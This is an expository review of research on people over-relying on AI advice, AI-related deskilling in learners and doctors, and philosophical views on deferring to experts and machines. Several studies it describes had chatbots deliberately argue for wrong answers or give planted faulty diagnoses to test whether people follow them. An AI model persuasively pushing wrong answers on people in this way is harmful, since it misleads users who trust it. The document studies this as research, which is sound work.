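The payments show how much this cost people. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, then answering is worthwhile only if:

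10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0

This means *p* must be above one half. In the experiment with reminders, people without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, so they lost about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, so they lost about 6 cents per question.

Answering would still have been sensible for someone who believed the AI was usually right. People may therefore have said "I don't know" less often because they held that mistaken belief, rather than because they were less aware of their own ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate these explanations. But people with AI also gave fewer right answers in total, so the AI did more than encourage guesses from people who had no idea. Some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

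### Doctors and medical students

Doctors might be better at spotting bad advice about diagnosis because they know the subject well. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When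 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the group with some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Participants with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

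These figures average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other cases, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, and part of the gap may be help that the physicians given wrong advice never got. Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped.

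Experience seems to protect people only partly against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

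A chatbot that nobody has rigged can also give wrong advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The students' accuracy rose overall, with 65 doing better and 26 doing worse. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy did not change. The students seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

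### Don't people usually ignore advice?

These results seem to conflict with decades of research on how people take advice. In a typical study, people estimate a number, see someone else's estimate, and can then revise their own. Researchers often measure the result as the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the advice:

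weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears an estimate of 160, and settles on 120, they have moved a third of the way towards the estimate they heard, so its weight is one third. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people usually move about this far, although they would be more accurate if they averaged the two estimates.

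People can be especially reluctant to take advice from machines. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they would do better to use it. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. But in 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's, which they called *algorithm appreciation*.

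The best evidence for reconciling these findings comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They asked students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had each student discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, which they had told which answers to argue for. The model argued for either the right answer to all of the first four questions or the wrong answer to all four. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

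In an experiment with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. For some students, a model always argued for the wrong answer. Others got only a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

| | Adviser was right on the first four | Adviser was wrong on the first four |
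|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, no feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **One-line hint, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **One-line hint, no feedback** | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students relied on a chatbot that had always been wrong at least as much as on one that had always been right. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.) With feedback, they became much warier of the inaccurate one. This helps explain why people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes defer to them. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had seen the algorithm fail, whereas Marcoccia's participants never learned that the AI was wrong.

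People may therefore start out favouring algorithms and turn against them only when they see them fail. In an experiment where students got no feedback, Jones and colleagues found that reliance started high and stayed high. In another experiment, where students did get feedback, they took advice from AI 83% of the time and from other people 65% of the time.

However, students whose feedback showed that the chatbot had been right four times were easier to mislead on the fifth question than students who got no feedback (67% against 38%). A good record is a sensible reason to trust an adviser, but it also makes people more likely to believe a rare mistake.

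The form of the advice also matters. Across all the conditions, conversations persuaded 42% of students, compared with 17% for one-line hints. Most older research used advice closer to the hints, such as a number or a choice between two options. A chatbot can answer objections and argue for a wrong answer. People also often ask it questions that have no halfway answer. Someone can move their estimate a third of the way from 100 sweets to 160, but they must either accept or reject a diagnosis.

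Jones and colleagues consistently found that people are also harder to sway when they are confident in their own answer. This may be one reason why the clinical officers in the Kenyan trial left so much good advice unused, while people guessing about films accepted almost anything. Having an answer before seeing the advice, as people in studies of advice normally do, may also make them harder to sway. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research at the university, reports that both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first.

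No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so their relative importance is uncertain. Jones and colleagues also tested only psychology students, in conversations that typically lasted a minute or two.

### Outside the laboratory

In ordinary use, good chatbots are wrong much less often than the ones in these experiments. The AI was wrong on about half of the puzzles, almost all of the film questions, and half of the cases for one group of Pakistani physicians. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but each one might be harder to catch, because people tend to look less closely at a machine that has been working well. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether "I don't know" disappears as much when the AI is usually right.

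Their film experiments also used a relatively weak model. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one, about a car in an Italian comedy, but often got the others right. Better models make this kind of error less common, but we can't tell from that how people will respond to the errors that remain. A strong model's mistakes may also be more plausible than a weak one's.

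The stakes were also low. Someone choosing a mortgage has much more reason to check an answer than someone who stands to lose 10 cents, and can easily consult another source. The small payments did make people more careful, so larger ones might do more, but we can't assume that high stakes solve the problem. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, despite the consequences for themselves and others. It also describes an experiment on shopping research in which people with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer they got.

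Participants may also trust a chatbot more when it is part of an experiment, since few would expect researchers to supply a faulty tool. People at work may behave differently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not test how physicians responded to wrong advice, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what physicians already thought.

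### Following a source that is usually right

A more basic objection is that the people in these experiments may have behaved sensibly, like the warehouse clerk who stops checking a reliable program. A patient who always follows her pharmacist's advice will sometimes act on a mistake, but we wouldn't normally say she has surrendered her judgement.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* makes this objection precise. It measures reliance only on questions where the person and the AI disagree. It then compares the person's choices with those of a perfectly rational person who has the same information, and who will still accept some wrong advice.

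Suppose a woman and an AI both answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and they disagree on 40. The AI is right on 35 of those and she is right on 5. If she can't tell which 5 she got right, she should side with the AI all 40 times, which means making five mistakes. Suppose instead that she sides with it 38 times, and it was right both times she overrode it. She then makes seven mistakes, and would have done better to trust the AI more. But the usual way of counting gives five cases of over-reliance and two of under-reliance, which makes it look as if she trusts the AI too much.

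The same argument could apply to Shaw and Nave's results. If we average the puzzles where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong, people with the chatbot in the first experiment got about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people without it, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time seems to have done slightly more good than harm.

We can also estimate what would happen with a better chatbot, if people consulted and followed it exactly as they did in the experiment. With the chatbot right on a share *q* of the puzzles, their accuracy would be:

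0.71*q* + 0.315(1 − *q*)

| Chatbot's accuracy (*q*) | People with the chatbot | Always following the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **36%** | 46% | 36% |
| **50%** | 51% | 50% |
| **80%** | 63% | 80% |
| **95%** | 69% | 95% |

The chatbot would be useful on average if it were right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, the main problem would be that people consulted it too little. People would probably use a chatbot that good more often, so the last two rows may be too pessimistic. But experiments that plant many errors clearly make reliance look worse than it would be with a reliable chatbot.

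The objection only partly excuses what people did. The puzzles are hard to solve, but checking an answer takes a few seconds. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. Participants with money and feedback overrode wrong advice twice as often as the others, so many people could evidently have caught more mistakes but didn't try.

A rational follower also needs some reason to believe that the source is usually right, and should become more cautious when it isn't. Without feedback, Jones's students did not become more cautious. In one experiment, they rated the chatbot that had given four wrong answers as less accurate than the one that had been right, but the two were equally persuasive on the last question, at about 90%.

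Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Nave's standard that a good AI system should help people when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong. The chatbot in his experiments clearly met only the first half. That may be acceptable while the chatbot is nearly always right. But people who accept wrong advice almost as readily as right advice depend on their source being accurate, and they may not notice if it gets worse.

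People may not know why a chatbot's advice is wrong, even when they can see that it is. After the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot rated how likely it was that it had made mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. They thought the two explanations about equally likely, even though the second was true and they had just seen the correct answer to every question.

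## Does relying on AI weaken people's own abilities?

People usually need to know something about a subject to catch a chatbot's mistakes. They mostly learn it by doing the kind of work they hand over to AI. Relying on AI could therefore make them worse at checking its output and at managing without it.

Beginners who use AI may never learn a skill properly. Experts may lose a skill because they stop practising it, which researchers call *deskilling*. People may also keep a skill but become less willing to make an effort. Randomised trials provide fairly good evidence that AI can interfere with learning, but the evidence that it makes experts worse is much weaker.

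### Working alone after losing the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 American adults solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

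People who had lost access to the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20% of these problems, while those who had worked alone skipped 11%. Since wrong guesses weren't penalized, Liu and colleagues take skipping as a sign that people were less willing to persist.

This comparison has a flaw, however. To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The rule removed only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group, but 43 of the 163 in the control group, so the AI group probably still contained about 44 people who would have failed without help. If those 44 had solved none of the last three problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about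 75%, much the same as the control group. That assumption is extreme, but the possibility means that the first trial can't show by itself that AI did any harm.

Liu and colleagues fixed the flaw in a second trial with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based only on those results. This time they excluded about the same share of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, then removed it at the point when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups lost something. A third trial, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

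| | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, first trial** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions, second trial** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the second trial, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that AI lowered people's scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them give up.

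People who copied answers probably missed some useful practice or disliked going back to doing the work themselves, since ten minutes is too short to forget how to subtract fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect disappears within an hour or builds up over months of use.

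### Taking answers and taking hints

In the second trial, the researchers also asked people how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for hints may be more diligent in the first place, so we can't conclude from this comparison that answers do harm and hints don't. Another 37 people said they hadn't used the assistant at all. They had worked alone, like the control group, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Their advantage must come from the kind of people they were, or from chance, and it is as large as the gap between people who took answers and people who took hints.

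*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on this point, because the researchers decided which kind of help students got. The trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Nearly 1,000 students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*), and a third group without AI. Everyone then took a test without AI.

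| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary chatbot** | 48% better | 17% worse |
| **Tutor that gave hints** | 127% better | about the same |

These are relative differences, so if students without AI averaged 60 on the test, those who practised with the ordinary chatbot would average about 50. The students who did best in practice learned no more than those who had no help, so success in practice was a poor guide to learning. The hints prevented the harm but didn't improve learning.

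The students might not have noticed any of this. Those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Many students also seem to want answers when nobody is supervising them. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that Anthropic found many college students apparently using its chatbot to get answers.

Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of earlier research, links students' unguided use of general chatbots with harm to their critical thinking. Bastani's trial, which compared two kinds of AI help in the same school, is consistent with this. The effect may also depend on what the AI replaces. A student who would otherwise have had little practice could gain from even a mediocre tutor, but one who would have worked through the problems alone may learn less with it.

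### Learning on the job

Adults who learn new skills at work may have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

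Programmers who had used AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27, and they weren't reliably faster at the tasks. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think programmers without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. If so, AI interfered most with the skill people need to check AI-written code. But the researchers hadn't originally planned to break down the results by question type, and the trial was small.

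Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use it used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite a stronger warning. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens.

They used the same kind of recordings to sort the programmers with AI into six groups:

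| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had it write all the code** | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| **Asked questions at first, then had it write the code** | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| **Had it find and fix errors repeatedly** | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| **Asked for code with explanations** | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
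| **Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it** | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, emphasises that the people who learned most used AI to understand the code as well as to produce it. The table is consistent with this, but the groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to work, so the two who scored 86% may have done so because they were already good programmers.

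A fairer test would vary how much people use AI rather than leave it up to them. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to do this by varying how many points people lost for using it. They gave 124 people puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone at the beginning and end. In between, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged, and the researchers randomly made that fraction small or large.

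People without AI improved the most, by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive AI and 1.32 for those with cheap AI. We would expect this order if AI hindered learning, but the difference between no AI and cheap AI passed only a lenient statistical test. The groups were equally accurate at the end, though the cheap-AI group was slower. Of the 82 people who could use AI, 33 never did, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

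Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help. How often they asked made no difference. This fits the results from the Turkish school, but here too, people chose for themselves how long to think.

### Do experienced doctors get worse?

Researchers have to study people who already have a skill to find out whether AI makes them lose it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. One of their main jobs is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

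In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before or after it was introduced. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% of those after.

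AI could have caused this by making the endoscopists search less actively. In a separate experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking growths. But the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards.

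Busy endoscopists may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between patients probably remained. She also notes that the study did not report how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

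The examinations with AI provide another reason for doubt. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. The endoscopists may have become much worse, with AI only partly making up for it. But a heavier workload or a change in patients would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues later wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

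Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a larger one in Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

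| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed reliably between the first and last stages. The figures for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish study found, though the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any deskilling may have worn off.

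*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a much longer Japanese study, analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Endoscopists there alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection without it did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the centre introduced AI continued to do well without it, and the others showed no significant change.

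This study was not randomised either, and its two groups of patients may not have been comparable. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists found invasive cancer in more than twice as many of the examinations without AI as with it. They suggest that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the study's researchers answer that there were only 47 cancers and that the patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. If so, those differences could also have hidden a decline in skill.

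These studies give little reason to think that AI quickly and permanently makes experienced endoscopists worse. The endoscopists could still do temporarily worse without AI during periods when they use it on other days. A trial could test this by randomly choosing which endoscopists get AI, then comparing how well they all do without it.

### Surveys, brain recordings and practice records

Much of the public worry about AI and thinking is based on weaker evidence. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. People would expect that from any tool that saves work, and the workers' reports don't show what they could still do without it.

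Kosmyna and colleagues, in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), recorded electrical activity in people's brains as they wrote essays. According to Zhou, people who used ChatGPT showed the least engagement in the recordings. The study was small, and lower activity during a task is not the same as a loss of ability. Someone adding up a bill with a calculator would probably also show less activity than someone doing it in their head.

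Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't prevent people from using AI. Yao compared users' practice records with the lists of people who qualified for two prestigious programming competitions where supervisors in the room do prevent it. The patterns were consistent with qualifying rounds that admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. Two programmers can therefore have equally good results on the website even though only one has learned much. But Yao could not control who used AI or how, so more committed programmers may have used it better.

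### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Few sailors can now find their position from the stars, because GPS does it faster and more accurately. Hardly anyone considers this a disaster. Keeping up an old skill takes time that people could spend learning a more useful one.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the Polish study, make a similar argument. If AI reliably spots growths, endoscopists can spend less effort on spotting them and more on getting a clear view of the whole bowel and deciding what to do next. The letter calls this *skill reallocation* and argues that it is not harmful in itself. A lower detection rate without AI would then matter only if endoscopists sometimes had to work without it, or if they needed the skill to notice when it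 was wrong.

How often they work without it makes a large difference. Suppose that using AI lowers an endoscopist's unaided detection rate by *d* percentage points, and that AI adds *g* points to whatever rate she can now achieve alone. If she has AI for a share *s* of her examinations, her overall rate will be higher than it was before AI arrived if:

*s* × *g* > *d*

If we accept the Polish fall of 6 points and use the average gain of 8.1 points from randomised trials, she needs AI in at least 74% of her examinations for a net gain. She gains 2.1 points if she uses it in all of them and loses about 2 if she uses it in half. Both inputs are uncertain, but if deskilling is real, using AI some of the time could be worse than using it always or never.

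The formula assumes that examinations without AI are no more important than the others, which is not true of every kind of work. If a chatbot is unavailable for an afternoon, an office worker can usually finish the report the next day, but the crew of a ship near a shoal can't wait for the navigation system to come back. A second tool can sometimes replace the old skill. On the *Royal Majesty*, the radio navigation system could have served as that second tool if the officers had kept checking it.

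The tool may also work normally but be unsuited to the case. Pedersen and colleagues note that patients with inflammatory bowel disease can have abnormal tissue that the AI was not trained to detect. An endoscopist who is used to waiting for the AI's marks may miss it too. People who have handled few ordinary cases themselves will have less experience to draw on when a problem is new to everyone.

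Finally, people may need the skill to check the tool. In the earlier formula for team accuracy, a reviewer who gets worse at the task will probably correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, so *r* will fall. People may not notice this decline, because the work will still look good whenever the AI is right. Wu and colleagues found that people did worse without AI than their results with it suggested, so an employer who sees only assisted work could easily overrate their staff.

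This doesn't justify preserving every skill that AI can replace. Some work, like the shop owner's receipts, is easy to check without the skill. And if AI is far better than people at a task, they may have little chance of catching its mistakes even with regular practice. The case for keeping a skill is strongest where trained people catch a fair share of serious errors that no other program would catch.

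Some skills are also worth learning because others depend on them. A calculator can do fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that someone who has never understood fractions can't learn algebra. Schools therefore have reason to teach some skills that students will later leave to machines, while a company could reasonably let its accountants forget long division.

People have to practise any skill worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to spend part of each shift controlling the plant by hand. They also want hospitals to record separately how well doctors do with and without AI.

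Such records would be especially useful for beginners. Most experts who now check AI's work learned their jobs without it, and the next generation may not get the same practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data could easily miss this. Usage data cover huge numbers of people but mostly show how they apply skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Nobody has proved that AI is eroding learning on a large scale, or measured learning well enough to rule that out.

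## When is it reasonable to let a machine decide?

Practising a skill is one reason to keep making decisions oneself, but nobody can decide everything for themselves. People already leave most questions about their health, their cars and the law to someone who knows more than they do. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when this is reasonable. They mostly had human experts in mind, but much of what they say applies to machines too.

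Suppose Ruth, who is 62 and sings in a choir, has cancer of the larynx, or voice box. She can have her larynx removed and lose her natural voice, or have radiotherapy and keep both. A computer program trained on thousands of patients' records predicts that 70% of people like her will be alive in five years with surgery, and 60% with radiotherapy.

Ruth's decision has three parts. The *forecast* is an estimate of how likely each outcome is, and the *weighing* is a judgement of how much each outcome matters. *Responsibility* means having to answer for the choice. To see how the forecast and the weighing fit together, let surviving with her voice be worth 1 to her, surviving without it be worth *v*, and not surviving be worth 0. Surgery is then better for her if:

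0.70*v* > 0.60

This means *v* must be above about 0.86. If the program is wrong and surgery gives her only a 65% chance, *v* must be above 0.92. Ruth therefore needs an accurate forecast, but even a perfect one wouldn't give her *v*. In *Speech and Survival* (1981), McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker put a similar choice to 37 healthy volunteers, and about one in five would have accepted a lower chance of survival to keep their voice.

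### Why it can be irrational to think for oneself

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observes that he believes countless things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If Ruth has good reason to think her oncologist has good reasons for a belief, then she has good reason to hold it too, even if she couldn't follow the evidence. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, most of her beliefs would be crude and uninformed.

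Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He thinks a patient whose doctors disagree should not settle the matter by reading up on her illness and diagnosing herself. She can raise objections, but only someone with the doctors' training can tell whether they are good.

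Hardwig does allow lay people to reject an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These grounds matter more to Ruth than to an oncologist, who could test the argument. They apply to programs too, so Ruth should be warier of the forecast if a surgical equipment maker paid for the program.

Hardwig defines experts by the long and systematic inquiry they have carried out, so a program may not be one. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even very accurate AI systems lack genuine expertise. This hardly matters for Ruth's forecast, because a good record gives her enough reason to believe it. People are right to believe a thermometer for the same reason, though it has no expertise either. Meehl found that tested formulas often predicted better than experts.

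But Hardwig limits his argument to questions on which there is evidence. His argument supports relying on the program for the forecast, but it doesn't obviously extend to *v*.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that submitting to someone else's will can be justified because a legitimate authority provides a service. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, and an authority is normally legitimate for them if they would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Many people would want to choose their own spouse, for example, even if a program would choose better.

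Ruth's reasons include staying alive and being able to sing. The program passes the test on the forecast if it predicts survival better than she can with whatever other help she has. It might fail for a specialist who predicts better than the program does, because the test compares the authority with the particular person who would follow it.

To do the weighing, the program would have to estimate more accurately than Ruth how much her voice matters to her. That is possible, since frightened people can misjudge what they will care about later. But if people ought to decide for themselves how their own bodies are treated, the program's track record on the weighing makes no difference.

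Raz also requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but Ruth has a practical reason to insist on it. If nobody can show her the program's record, she can't tell a good program from a bad one.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) extends Raz's test to belief. Someone else's belief has authority for Ruth if she judges, after careful reflection, that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working out the answer herself. Zagzebski thinks a satellite navigation system can have this kind of authority, and on her view the program could too.

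In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, McMyler (2014) thinks this stretches the word "authority" too far. If he copies his neighbour's gardening because she is good at it, he isn't obeying her, since she hasn't told him to do anything. He argues that real authority involves acts, such as orders, that people perform to give others reasons. If he is right, Ruth may have excellent reasons to believe the program without owing it obedience.

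### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose Ruth has a hunch that radiotherapy offers the better chance of survival, but the program favours surgery. Zagzebski says that an authority's belief should *pre-empt* a person's other reasons, which means it should replace them rather than be weighed alongside them. She and Raz argue that people who follow a better judge only some of the time will do worse than those who always follow it.

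Suppose that, across many patients like Ruth, the program picks the treatment with the better survival rate 90% of the time, patients pick it by hunch 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The program and the patients would disagree in 42% of cases. If patients followed their hunches in a random quarter of those cases and the program in the rest, their accuracy would fall from 90% to 82.5%.

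In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) prefers to treat the machine's output as one strong reason among others. He worries that people will assume an accurate system has already considered everything they know. He also points out that AI systems may give no sign of doubt when they are wrong, so people may not realise their trust is misplaced. Current chatbots can express doubt and explain their answers, but they can also give convincing explanations for wrong answers.

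In practice, the two views often give the same advice. Suppose the program picks the treatment with the better survival rate 90% of the time and hunches like Ruth's do so 60% of the time, with independent errors. If the program favours surgery and her hunch favours radiotherapy, and neither option looked better beforehand, the odds in favour of surgery are:

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 6 to 1

Ruth's hunch reduces the chance that surgery is better from 90% to about 86%, which is not enough to change her choice. If the hunch came from facts the program had already used, it should count for even less. But if she knows that an old injury makes surgery unusually dangerous for her, and the program's data didn't include it, that could outweigh the forecast.

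Lange's own rule makes room for this. Ruth should defer by default, but hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the program.
- There is evidence that the program is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
- Ruth has independent reasons that the program plausibly did not consider.

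People may find exceptions whenever they dislike the answer. A singer who badly wants to keep her voice can easily persuade herself that her case is special. To guard against this, she could give the program the missing fact and see whether the forecast changes.

### Moral questions and the value of understanding

Suppose Ruth also looks after her husband, who has dementia, and her voice calms him when he is frightened. She could know every medical fact and still be unsure whether she owes it to him to choose the treatment that gives her the best chance of being alive in five years or the one that lets her go on talking to him.

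Nobody would find it strange if Ruth relied on a reliable program's forecast that she has a 70% chance with surgery, but many people would find it strange if the program's answer were her only reason for believing she has a duty to choose surgery. The philosopher Sarah McGrath examines this contrast in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). It is especially puzzling for moral realists, who believe that moral questions have objectively right answers. If such answers exist, some people or machines could be better at finding them, and it isn't obvious why we shouldn't defer to those people or machines.

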